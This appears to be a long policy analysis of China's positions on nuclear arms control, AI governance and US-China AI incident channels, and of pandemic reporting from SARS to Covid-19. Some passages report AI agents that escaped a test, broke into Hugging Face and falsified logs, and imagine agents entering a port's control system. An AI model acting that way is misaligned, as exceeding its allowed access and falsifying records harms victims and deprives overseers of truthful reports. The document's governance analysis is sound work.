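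Tong Zhao, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, gives a more political explanation. In 2024 he argued in Foreign Affairs that Chinese leaders value a larger arsenal as a sign of national strength. He thinks they hope it will persuade Washington to accept China's rise and stop trying to contain it, though they may not know exactly how the extra weapons would be useful in a war. If he is right, technical concessions on missile defence might not stop the build-up, because the leaders' main worry is American hostility.

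These explanations lead to somewhat different predictions. A sprint to equality should continue well past 1,000 warheads, whereas a force meant for retaliation should stop growing once China's leaders think enough of it would survive a first strike. Zhao's explanation suggests that growth depends on relations with Washington. The apparent slowdown in 2025 is hard to reconcile with a sprint, but the new silos leave room for one later. More than one explanation could be true, since Xi may want status while his generals want weapons that would survive an attack. Zhang's and Zhao's accounts make the build-up easier to understand, but they don't make it harmless, because American planners who see the silos still can't see why China built them.

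### Which cuts would be fair?

The dispute about who should move first is partly about which numbers to compare. SIPRI estimates that in January 2026 Russia had 5,420 warheads, the United States 5,042 and China 620, including retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Two simplified formulas illustrate what each side says it wants. One would halve the two largest arsenals and place no obligations on China yet, and the other would set a common ceiling of 1,000 warheads.

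| | Now | Two largest cut by half | Common ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 | 2,710 | 1,000 |
| United States | 5,042 | 2,521 | 1,000 |
| China | 620 | 620 | 620, with room to reach 1,000 |
| All three | 11,082 | 5,851 | 2,620 to 3,000 |
| American warheads per Chinese warhead | 8.1 | 4.1 | 1.6, or 1 if China reaches the ceiling |

A Chinese official could call the first formula fair because the countries with the most weapons would give up the most. Even after such a cut, the United States would have four warheads for each Chinese one. If all three countries halved their arsenals instead, China would have 310 warheads and the United States would still have eight times as many. A freeze at present levels would also preserve that ratio.

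An American official would object that the United States would destroy 2,521 warheads and get no promise from China in return. If China went back to adding 100 warheads a year, it would match the reduced American arsenal in about 19 years. At its 2025 pace it would need 95 years, but no American government would want to rely on China keeping to that pace.

A common ceiling seems fair to Americans because the same rule would apply to everyone and China would finally have a limit that others could inspect. But a ceiling of 1,000 warheads would heavily favor China. The United States would have to cut its arsenal by 80% and Russia by 82%, while China could increase its own by 61%. The United States would also face two rivals with up to 2,000 warheads between them, twice its own total, compared with about 1.2 times today.

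American governments are therefore likely to find a low ceiling too demanding and want a higher one. But a ceiling of, say, 4,000 would have little effect on China for decades, and Beijing would see it as permission for the United States and Russia to keep their advantage.

This comparison also shows that the size of the American arsenal can't be China's only objection to limits. A ceiling of 1,000 would bring China much closer to equality than the cuts it demands from others. But China would also have to say how many warheads it has and let others check, and according to the Polish analysis, its doctrine makes this the hardest part to accept.

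The result also depends on what negotiators count. The United States and Russia each have about 1,800 warheads on missiles or at bomber bases, while China has at most 34 deployed. A ceiling of 1,000 deployed warheads would require the two larger powers to withdraw about 800 each and let China deploy nearly 1,000 more. Counting missiles and bombers would give yet another result, because China is already close to the other two in land-based missiles. Any of these measures is defensible, so each government can choose the one that puts most of the burden on the others.

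### The record from 2022 to 2026

In January 2022, the leaders of the P5 declared that a nuclear war cannot be won, repeating words that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had first agreed on in 1985. Gittings thinks the statement was also meant to weaken support for the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. Russia invaded Ukraine less than two months later and then made repeated nuclear threats. Because the statement set no limits and no procedure for a crisis, the other four states could do little except remind Moscow of its words.

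In November 2023 American and Chinese officials held arms control talks. The Americans wanted China to say more about its arsenal and to agree on ways to reduce the risk of war, but the talks made little progress. In 2024 China suspended them, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Those sales are a serious grievance for Beijing, which claims the island, but they have nothing to do with the size of anyone's nuclear arsenal, and the Americans had not been asking China to cut its warheads. China had in effect added a second condition even for talks about avoiding accidents. It is also hard to see how the suspension helped China, since Taiwan is the most likely place for a war between the two countries to start.

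Presidents Xi and Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The pledge was new, and it didn't require either leader to reveal anything or give up a weapon. No formal talks followed, according to Actualno's summary of a New York Times report, and nobody has yet taken up Sun Chenghao's idea of extending the pledge to other nuclear states. Chinese military researchers have warned that if the United States uses AI to make nuclear decisions faster, its rivals will have less time to react, and the pledge does not prevent this.

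#### The end of the old limits

The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Portal Obronny reports that Putin offered to keep observing the main limits while negotiators worked on a replacement, and that Trump refused.

China's case became considerably stronger when the two largest nuclear powers stopped even limiting their own arsenals, because Chinese officials had long said that those powers should go first. The United States could have kept the old limits for a year or two while it tried to bring China in, even though some Americans had argued that a treaty without China no longer made sense. With 1,550 deployed warheads, it would still have had far more than China.

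In May 2026 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document at their five-yearly review, according to the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun. In SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the institute's Hans Kristensen said that the nuclear powers were sidelining their disarmament commitments and "flexing their nuclear muscles". SIPRI expects the number of warheads in the world, which has fallen since the Cold War, to start rising again in the coming years.

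#### The Shenzhen summit

Trump wanted three-way talks with Russia and China on "denuclearisation". When a reporter asked about this on 16 October 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China's nuclear forces were not remotely on the same scale as those of the United States and Russia. According to the Russian news agency Sputnik, she said it was unfair, unreasonable and impossible to ask China to join disarmament talks at this stage.

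Five weeks later, on 19 November, Xi hosted Trump and Putin in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) of their joint declaration has four short points, and only the last concerns nuclear weapons. In it the leaders repeated the Reagan-Gorbachev formula and said that their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

The three leaders set no date or agenda for the dialogue, promised no limits on their arsenals and no inspections, and did not mention nuclear testing or human control of nuclear weapons. Xi had suggested regular high-level meetings and a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis, but neither idea appears in the declaration. Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times.

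The promise of a dialogue is still a change, because China had always refused arms-control negotiations with the United States and Russia together. It had taken part only in two-way talks with Washington and in meetings of the P5. According to an analysis in the American magazine Responsible Statecraft, as summarised by the Lebanese site Lebanon24, the most important result of the summit was China's willingness to discuss nuclear risks in a special three-way format. The value of that willingness depends on what follows, since the P5's own nuclear discussions, held since about 2010, have produced no measurable arms control.

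### What Xi left out

Xi said before the meeting that nuclear weapons should be "completely prohibited and thoroughly destroyed over time". The Arms Control Association noted that he did not repeat China's usual position that it will not join arms control until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. An optimist could take the omission as a sign that China might now negotiate about its own arsenal.

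The omission is very weak evidence that China has changed its policy. Mao had clearly stated the old position only five weeks earlier, and Li had told the UN much the same thing that day. Governments usually announce a change to a policy this important, or at least let their officials hint at it. Xi also wanted the summit he was hosting to succeed, and opening it by telling his two guests to disarm first would have been awkward. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* still describes the demand as China's current position.

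Some evidence suggests that the Chinese were also making the demand in private. On the morning of the summit, Trump told Fox News that he would love China to stop building nuclear weapons, and that the Chinese had asked whether he would cut his own by 2,000. No Chinese official seems to have confirmed this casual remark. If it is accurate, Beijing's condition has become more specific and perhaps easier to meet. A cut of 2,000 would reduce the total American inventory by 40%, to 3,042, which is still almost five times China's. It would reduce the usable stockpile of about 3,700 by more than half. Trump called cuts on that scale "a hard thing" for him, although he also said that a country needs only about ten nuclear weapons.

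Xi did not repeat the condition, which may still be useful in diplomacy because his officials can join a dialogue about risks without seeming to retreat. That is a reason to test China's position in talks, but it would be a mistake to assume that it has already changed.

News from the following weeks does little to support the optimistic reading. Qatar Day's *Trump Says China Expanding Nuclear Arsenal at Rapid Pace* (2026) reports that the day after the summit, Trump told reporters China was expanding its arsenal rapidly and could catch up with the United States within a decade. To match the present American stockpile by then, China would have to add more than 300 warheads a year, about three times its fastest recent pace. It could catch up much sooner in land-based missiles. Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the dialogue, saying it would be dangerous for the three powers not to talk.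 The New York Times report also says Xi has not accepted Trump's calls for China to join arms-control commitments.

### Steps that do not have to wait

China's argument about arsenal size is a reasonable response to a request for cuts but a poor one to a request for a hotline. A country with 620 warheads has as much reason as one with 5,000 to avoid a war that starts by mistake, and arguably more, since a surprise attack could destroy a larger share of its weapons and it might feel more pressure to use them early.

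The most practical early step may be for China, Russia and the United States to warn one another before they test long-range missiles, so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. The European Council on Foreign Relations notes that Russia already has such agreements with both the United States and China. China and the United States have no such agreement with each other, and Beijing has rejected calls for new ones. But it voluntarily notified Washington before two missile tests over the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026. Such notices do not reveal how many warheads China has or where it keeps them.

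China could also set up a centre to receive these warnings day and night. The United States and Russia each have one, and on 11 September 2001 Washington used its centre to assure Moscow that American forces were not going on alert against Russia. A Chinese centre would fit Xi's proposal for communication in a crisis. Responsible Statecraft suggests that Washington and Moscow should treat his proposal as sincere and propose emergency channels that are tested regularly.

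A limit on missiles and bombers would be much more ambitious. The arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, whom the European Council on Foreign Relations cites, thinks that China would probably stay below New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it filled all its launchers. China, Russia and the United States could therefore promise to observe that limit without China giving up anything it now has. It would be the first numerical limit China has accepted on its nuclear forces. However, the promise would be fragile without inspections, because satellite images show how many silos there are but not always which are loaded.

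Russia has said that any new agreement should include Britain and France. Both resist, arguing as China does that their arsenals are small, though China's arsenal is now larger than theirs combined. Britain and France already give notice of their missile launches, so joining an agreement on launch warnings would require almost no change from them. That might make it easier for China to join too, since the agreement would then apply to all five recognised nuclear powers and look less like an American attempt to restrain Beijing.

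## Artificial intelligence and the step from talks to limits

Chinese diplomats can respond to calls for nuclear cuts by pointing to the much larger American and Russian arsenals. They can't make a similar argument about AI, because Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable models and the government already decides which of them the Chinese public may use. Chinese leaders regularly say that AI must stay under human control, but it is disputed whether they would limit what Chinese developers build and let outsiders verify those limits.

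### What Chinese officials have signed and said

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In it, the foreign ministry asks developers to make AI more predictable and easier to explain, and to keep it always under human control. It asks governments to test systems according to their risk and to stop terrorists and organised criminals from misusing them. These requests apply to Chinese and foreign companies alike, but the ministry names no kind of system that China itself would forbid. It also criticises countries that use their technological lead to obstruct others, presumably with American chip controls in mind.

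In November 2023, at a summit in Britain, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, one of the frankest statements on AI risk it has endorsed. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, either through deliberate misuse or by not doing what people intend. They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also agreed that developers of the most powerful systems have an especially strong responsibility to test them. By signing, China accepted that this responsibility applies to Alibaba and DeepSeek as well as OpenAI, although the declaration is not binding.

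The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 is longer and milder. Much of it concerns data, computing infrastructure and help for poorer countries. Its safety section calls for risk testing, sharing information about threats, emergency plans and "a widely recognized safety governance framework", as quoted by MIRI, but says little about what the framework should prevent.

Xi was more direct at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, where he warned of a loss of control. In the passage that MIRI reproduces, he called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". He had given the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, a very similar list in April 2025, which is evidence against the suspicion that he talks about AI safety only to impress foreigners.

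| Text | What it would require of China's own developers | Loss of control | Catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Testing by level of risk, and human control at all times | Implied | Misuse by terrorists, with no weapon named |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Safety testing of the most powerful models | Yes | Yes, in cybersecurity and biotechnology |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | Risk testing and emergency plans | Not by name | Misuse in general |
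| Xi's Shanghai speech, 2026 | Whatever the new laws and monitoring require | Yes | "Malicious use" in general |

None of the four contains a threshold, such as an ability a model must not have or a test it must pass, so a Chinese company could not tell from them when it had to stop.

The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries, and it declares that AI governance is "vital to the future of humanity". MIRI dates the association's founding to June 2025, though its organisers had already presented it at the AI summit in Paris that February. In a 2025 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest found that it was a network of existing universities and laboratories whose main job was to speak for China abroad, and that it was not set up to do much testing at home. Its leaders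 include some of the Chinese scientists who have warned of human extinction, so it can probably get officials to listen, but it has no power to delay a model.

### What binds Chinese companies

Under rules in force since August 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China requires a company to pass a security assessment and register its model before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The American government has never had a general power of this kind over chatbots.

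The assessment mostly concerns what a model says. In 2024, China's main cybersecurity standards committee told companies to test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and a later version of these instructions became a national standard in November 2025. Most of the risks fall under offences against "core socialist values", discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of personal rights. Companies also need a separate set of at least 500 questions that the model should not answer, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. These tests are good at detecting a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party, but they weren't designed to show whether a model could guide someone through making a virus, or whether it behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

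The rules also exempt research and internal use, which is a large gap because a dangerous system can do harm long before it is released to the public. If a Chinese company used an unreleased model in an exercise like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in, the registration rules would not apply, and other laws would punish any break-in only after it happened.

Chinese officials have addressed extreme AI risks in documents that do not bind companies. The standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The framework covers models that spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and systems that escape human control. A provision in the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, requires the state to strengthen AI risk monitoring and safety supervision, but sets no standard for laboratories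 to meet. Six months after the law took effect, Xi was still calling for laws and emergency systems, so he presumably considered the existing ones inadequate.

China's record up to early 2026 fits the sceptical view quite well that Beijing regulates threats to the party but only discusses threats to humanity. One reason for hope is that China could test models for dangerous abilities without a new agency, by adding the tests to an assessment that companies already have to pass. The delay is partly due to unsettled science, since experts in other countries haven't agreed on pass marks either. But the government already specifies a 95% refusal rate for political and other forbidden questions, so it could have made a start on tests for biological weapons risks.

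### What the companies publish

Chinese developers have made voluntary promises similar to those of Western companies. In May 2024 Zhipu AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, together with OpenAI, Google and others. Each company promised to publish a framework naming the risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep those risks below the limit. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025, but Zhipu and some other signatories missed the deadline. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments to test their models for weaknesses, set up safety teams and be more open, but these commitments did not include a promise like the one in Seoul to halt development or deployment if risks could not be kept below a limit.

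The most detailed Chinese work is a framework for managing extreme risks that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote with Concordia AI in July 2025. Under the framework, a model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards before release, and one that crosses a red line should not be used or developed further until its makers have reduced the danger.

The laboratory then tested a range of Chinese and foreign models from mid-2025 for skills such as hacking, deception, copying themselves and helping with biological and chemical weapons. It found none beyond a red line. Most were past the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people, and the researchers could not rule out that most were past it for biology and chemistry too. AI has improved so much since then that these results give no reassurance about the models of late 2026.

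The tests still show that Chinese researchers can write the kind of limit that the government's texts lack. No regulator has required companies to use it, and most of the developers that Concordia surveyed had not published the results of their risk evaluations. This secrecy matters more internationally than it would domestically, because Chinese regulators can demand a company's test results in private, while an American official has little evidence of whether China is showing restraint except what companies publish.

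### Declarations on military AI

None of these rules cover armed forces, so the only available evidence on military AI is what China signs. At a conference in The Hague in February 2023, China joined the United States and dozens of other countries in calling for responsible military use of AI. It did not endorse the political declaration that the United States drew up on the same subject that year. At a second conference, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries adopted a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, neither China nor the United States endorsed the final document.

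China turned down the Seoul blueprint, which included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but Xi accepted that principle two months later in his meeting with Biden. China therefore had no objection to the principle when it refused the blueprint. It may have disliked other parts of the text, or preferred not to sign what American allies had drafted. This is mildly encouraging, because it means China can refuse to join a declaration without rejecting its contents.

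China said in 2018 that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its diplomats defined these so narrowly that the ban would exclude nearly every autonomous weapon that armies are developing. Their definition covers only weapons that, among other things, nobody can switch off once they have started and that expand their abilities beyond what people expect, and armies have no good reason to buy such weapons.

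### Geneva and the scientists' red lines

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting specifically on AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Xi and Biden had agreed to it the previous November. The Americans, led by officials from the White House and the State Department, raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese, led by a foreign ministry official, complained about American restrictions on their technology industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round under Biden. That year each country co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly, but the resolutions required little of either country.

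Scientists got much further, partly because they had nothing to give up. In March 2024 Chinese and Western researchers in the International Dialogues on AI Safety met in Beijing and agreed on five red lines. No AI system, they said, should be able to:

1. copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
2. take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
3. substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
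4. carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm;
5. consistently mislead its makers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines.

They also asked governments to register large training runs, so that officials would know about a dangerous model before it existed. China requires registration much later, when a company wants to offer a finished product to the public. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, participants in the dialogues called for red lines that other countries could verify.

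The red lines are specific enough to be broken. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came close to breaking the fourth, depending on how serious one considers the damage. They also falsified logs, which is something like what the fifth is meant to prevent. No government had adopted the lines as law, so the question of consequences never came up.

### The agreement of September 2026

Government talks resumed more than two years after Geneva, this time between trade negotiators. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September 2026. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to set up a formal dialogue and an "incident line", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Bessent wanted the two sides to agree on the main dangers, and mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and non-state hackers. Xi and Trump confirmed the arrangement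 in Washington that week.

The Chinese foreign ministry said that the US and Chinese presidents had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports. The White House used nearly the same words, but with "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI", as quoted by Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

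The White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence. Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this. Its foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint, and kept using its own. This was the only visible disagreement, and the choice of word required nothing of either government. Neither had publicly committed itself on questions that might require something of it, such as which incidents one country must report to the other.

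On 28 September, a foreign reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether China was changing its position on AI governance. The reporter said, in a question Sputnik quotes in full, that China had long favoured broad, worldwide rules on matters such as ethics and human control, while the United States wanted a narrow focus on safety and warnings, and that the new arrangement looked more like the American approach. According to Xinhua, the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to talk to the United States through the new dialogue. He did not say whether China's position had changed. In practice, China had accepted a two-country arrangement on safety while still holding that all countries should make the rules.

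The choice of negotiators may matter as much as the wording. Bessent and He run the trade talks, and preparations for the next round took place within those talks, as United Daily News, a Taiwanese outlet, reports. This gives the AI dialogue two very senior officials who meet often, but it also ties a channel for emergencies to a relationship full of threats and deadlines. The trade truce had been due to expire on 10 November, and the two governments extended it by only two months. China suspended its nuclear talks with Washington in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan, so it could easily suspend the AI dialogue over computer chips.

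### What happened in Shenzhen

Expectations for November were modest but fairly concrete. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release and to create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also spoke of reconciling competition with "the responsibilities of leadership".

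Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi asked that the two countries work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control", as translated in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, though he also said that it had "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. EconoTimes points out that the Chinese account of their meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

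The day after, Trump told reporters that he and Xi were going to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports. He did not explain what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them.

Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, but his wording left the scope unclear. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. The second version could let an army use AI to choose a hundred targets a day after a single human approval at the start of a war, whereas the first would require a person to review each target.

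Even read generously, the commitment by Trump and Xi to keep humans in charge of military AI is weak. VOA reports that it appears in no written statement. The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the commitment. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations. The machine would then effectively be making the decisions, even with a human involved in each one.

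The officials' exchange on AI seems to have been separate from the presidents' summit in Shenzhen. The governments had set it for November, and many people expected it at or around the summit, but United Daily News reports that the governments later confirmed the 27th. In the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, five days after the presidents met, Gilad Abiri still described the exchange as upcoming. The rules for the incident channel were still unsettled when the presidents left Shenzhen.

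### What an incident channel needs

In a hypothetical incident, an American company's AI agents escape a test and enter the control system of a Chinese port. Cranes stop, and Chinese engineers trace the intrusion to servers in the United States. The channel would help only if several things then went right in quick succession.

The American government has to learn that an incident has happened. Paul Triolo, a technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require AI companies to report serious incidents. Each country has part of such a system. Since November 2025 China has required operators of damaged networks to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but this duty falls mainly on the victim, and officials may learn nothing from the reports about a fault inside an AI laboratory. A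 2025 California law requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But California is not a party to the talks, and 15 days would be far too long in the port case.

A duty to report also can't help if the company doesn't know what its system has done. The attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July 2026, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. For a week, an American official who asked the company about the attack might have got the wrong answer. A useful reporting rule must therefore also require companies to monitor running agents and preserve records that the agents can't alter.

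Both governments have to agree on what an incident is. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether it would mean a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. But the victim may be unable to tell the two apart, as Xiao warned, and would be calling to find out. A definition based on effects, such as an AI system disrupting a hospital or a power grid in the other country, would work better because the victim can see the effects.

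The two governments need a threshold for alerting each other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the focus to be on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would give earlier warning, but automated break-ins may become so common that the people receiving the alerts stop reading them. Chan's would produce few alerts, all important, but some would come after the damage. The governments could use both, with routine notices between technical staff for break-ins and urgent calls for serious harm. Sisson adds that anything affecting nuclear command should reach the leaders quickly.

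EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. These omissions matter because a working line doesn't guarantee a reply. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and Beijing declined. An office with technical staff and standing permission to reply would be harder to silence than a minister, whose refusal to talk is itself a political signal.

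The message also has to be believable. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article quoted by The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche calls the hotline "a step in the right direction" but says it is unclear how either side would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. An attacker would also claim it was an accident. The best evidence Washington could send would be information an attacker would not want to reveal, such as which accounts the agents were using and how to shut them out. If Chinese engineers can use that information to stop the intrusion, they have good reason to believe the rest of the message.

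That kind of help reveals something about the sender's systems. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. Companies will also have reasons to hesitate. Bessent reasonably says that AI developers should be liable for what their agents do, but a company that expects a lawsuit will want its lawyers to read a warning before it goes to Beijing. A government could partly solve this by making delay cost the company more than the original accident.

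### Whether more is attainable

Most analysts expect the dialogue to stop well short of limits. Chan told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" any time soon. He also thinks Trump is more willing to allow talks because he is confident in the American lead. If so, a Chinese breakthrough might end them. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do within its own system. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University considered the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but said it would not change America's choice to compete with China.

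Abiri would go further. He calls the channel a good first step but points out in Caixin that an incident report only works after something has gone wrong. He argues that the natural next topic is what developers must do before they release a powerful system. He sees an obstacle in an idea that has become US government policy.

Sharing test methods, as Bessent described, would be a start on Abiri's topic and would not require either country to limit anything. The two governments could then agree on a common test, for example of whether a model helps with biological weapons, and later tell each other the results. The hard part would come next, when they would have to promise to hold back any model that fails. Such a promise would still be difficult to check, but a rival who knew the test could at least run it on any model whose files were public. Many leading Chinese models are public in this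 way, which makes this part of China's industry easier to check than most of America's.

Chips will probably come up long before then. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent also said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. From Beijing's point of view, Washington has already limited Chinese AI unilaterally, without offering anything in return. Chinese negotiators would very likely ask for looser chip restrictions in exchange for any further limit, and it is hard to imagine this American government agreeing.

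Washington's attitude also makes China's intentions harder to judge. As long as Trump opposes anything that might "control or stifle" AI, nobody is offering Xi a joint limit to accept or refuse, and he can call for human control without finding out how a limit would affect Chinese companies. The best available test of Chinese policy is therefore what China requires of its own developers. The Cyberspace Administration could require them to test for the dangers that the standards committee has already listed, extend the requirement to models that companies use only internally, and publish which test result would block a release. China could do this without any other country's agreement and would probably lose little, since a model that helps people make biological weapons endangers the Chinese government as much as any other.

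## Pandemics and the sharing of information

The first country to report a new disease is often penalised for it. When scientists in southern Africa announced the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, dozens of governments banned travellers from the region within days. A government that expects such treatment has a reason to wait, although other countries need the warning most in the first few weeks. China has faced this choice twice, with the new coronaviruses that caused SARS and Covid-19. Chinese officials say China told the world promptly in 2020 and then helped other countries on a huge scale. Critics say it withheld information when other countries needed it most. Drexel and Kelley based much of their fear of hidden AI accidents on this record.

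### What a government has to report

The International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization (WHO) administers, bind nearly every state. When national officials learn of an urgent health event, they have 48 hours to assess whether it is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it is likely to spread to other countries, and whether other countries are likely to restrict travel or trade because of it. If it meets at least two of these criteria, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours and keep sending details such as laboratory results and numbers of deaths. For a few diseases, including SARS and any new type of human influenza, the government must notify WHO of even a single case.

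WHO can also act on reports from doctors or the press. It can ask a government to verify them, and the government must send a first reply within 24 hours. If the government won't cooperate, WHO may tell other states what it knows, and its director-general can declare an international emergency over the affected country's objections. But WHO can't fine anyone or enter a country uninvited. Amendments in force since September 2025 created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", but no penalties. The UN emergency platform that Guterres wanted would not have added any either.

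The 24-hour limit starts only when national officials have finished their assessment, so a local official who keeps bad news from them can delay the report for weeks without anyone missing the deadline.

### From SARS to Covid-19

Governments wrote these rules largely because of SARS. The earlier regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no specific legal duty to report the strange pneumonia that appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002. Provincial officials knew of an outbreak by January but kept their findings secret. On 10 February 2003 WHO asked Beijing about rumours of a deadly disease, and the next day the health ministry reported 305 cases. Later that month a doctor from Guangdong infected other guests at a Hong Kong hotel, who carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

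SARS killed 774 people worldwide. In Beijing, officials left patients in military hospitals out of the case count until a retired army surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists about them in April. The government then dismissed the health minister and the city's mayor, and raised the number of confirmed cases in Beijing from 37 to 339.

After the SARS epidemic, China changed its handling of outbreaks considerably. It built an online system through which hospitals could report directly to the national disease centre. When the SARS virus escaped from a Beijing laboratory in 2004, infecting nine people and killing one, the government disclosed the accident and punished senior officials. In 2013 it reported a new bird flu, H7N9, and published the virus's genome the same day. But Gittings points out that the emergency ministry China created in 2018 dealt mainly with fires, floods and droughts,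 and was not in charge of public health emergencies when Covid-19 arrived.

| | SARS | H7N9 bird flu | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known patient falls ill | 16 November 2002 | 19 February 2013 | 1 or 8 December 2019 |
| First Chinese report | 11 February 2003, after WHO asked | 31 March 2013 | 31 December 2019, in a public notice |
| Days between the two | 87 | 40 | 23 to 30 |
| Genome made public | Mid-April 2003, by a Canadian laboratory | 31 March 2013 | 11 January 2020 |

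By these dates, China was faster with Covid-19 than with SARS or H7N9. The trouble lies in what Chinese officials and scientists already knew at each point:

- 28 December 2019: a researcher in Beijing sends a nearly complete genome to GenBank, a public American database. Its staff ask for technical details, get no reply and never publish the sequence.
- 31 December: Wuhan's health commission announces 27 cases of pneumonia, and WHO's office in China learns of them from the notice.
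- 3 January 2020: China starts sending WHO regular reports. Police in Wuhan reprimand Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat.
- 5 January: by this date three government laboratories and a team in Shanghai have sequenced the virus, according to an Associated Press investigation. The first had finished on 2 January.
- 11 January: the Shanghai team, led by Zhang Yongzhen, publishes the genome through an Australian colleague without official permission. The authorities close Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the next day.
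- 12 January: China gives WHO the genome.
- 20 January: Chinese officials confirm that the virus passes between people. They lock down Wuhan three days later.

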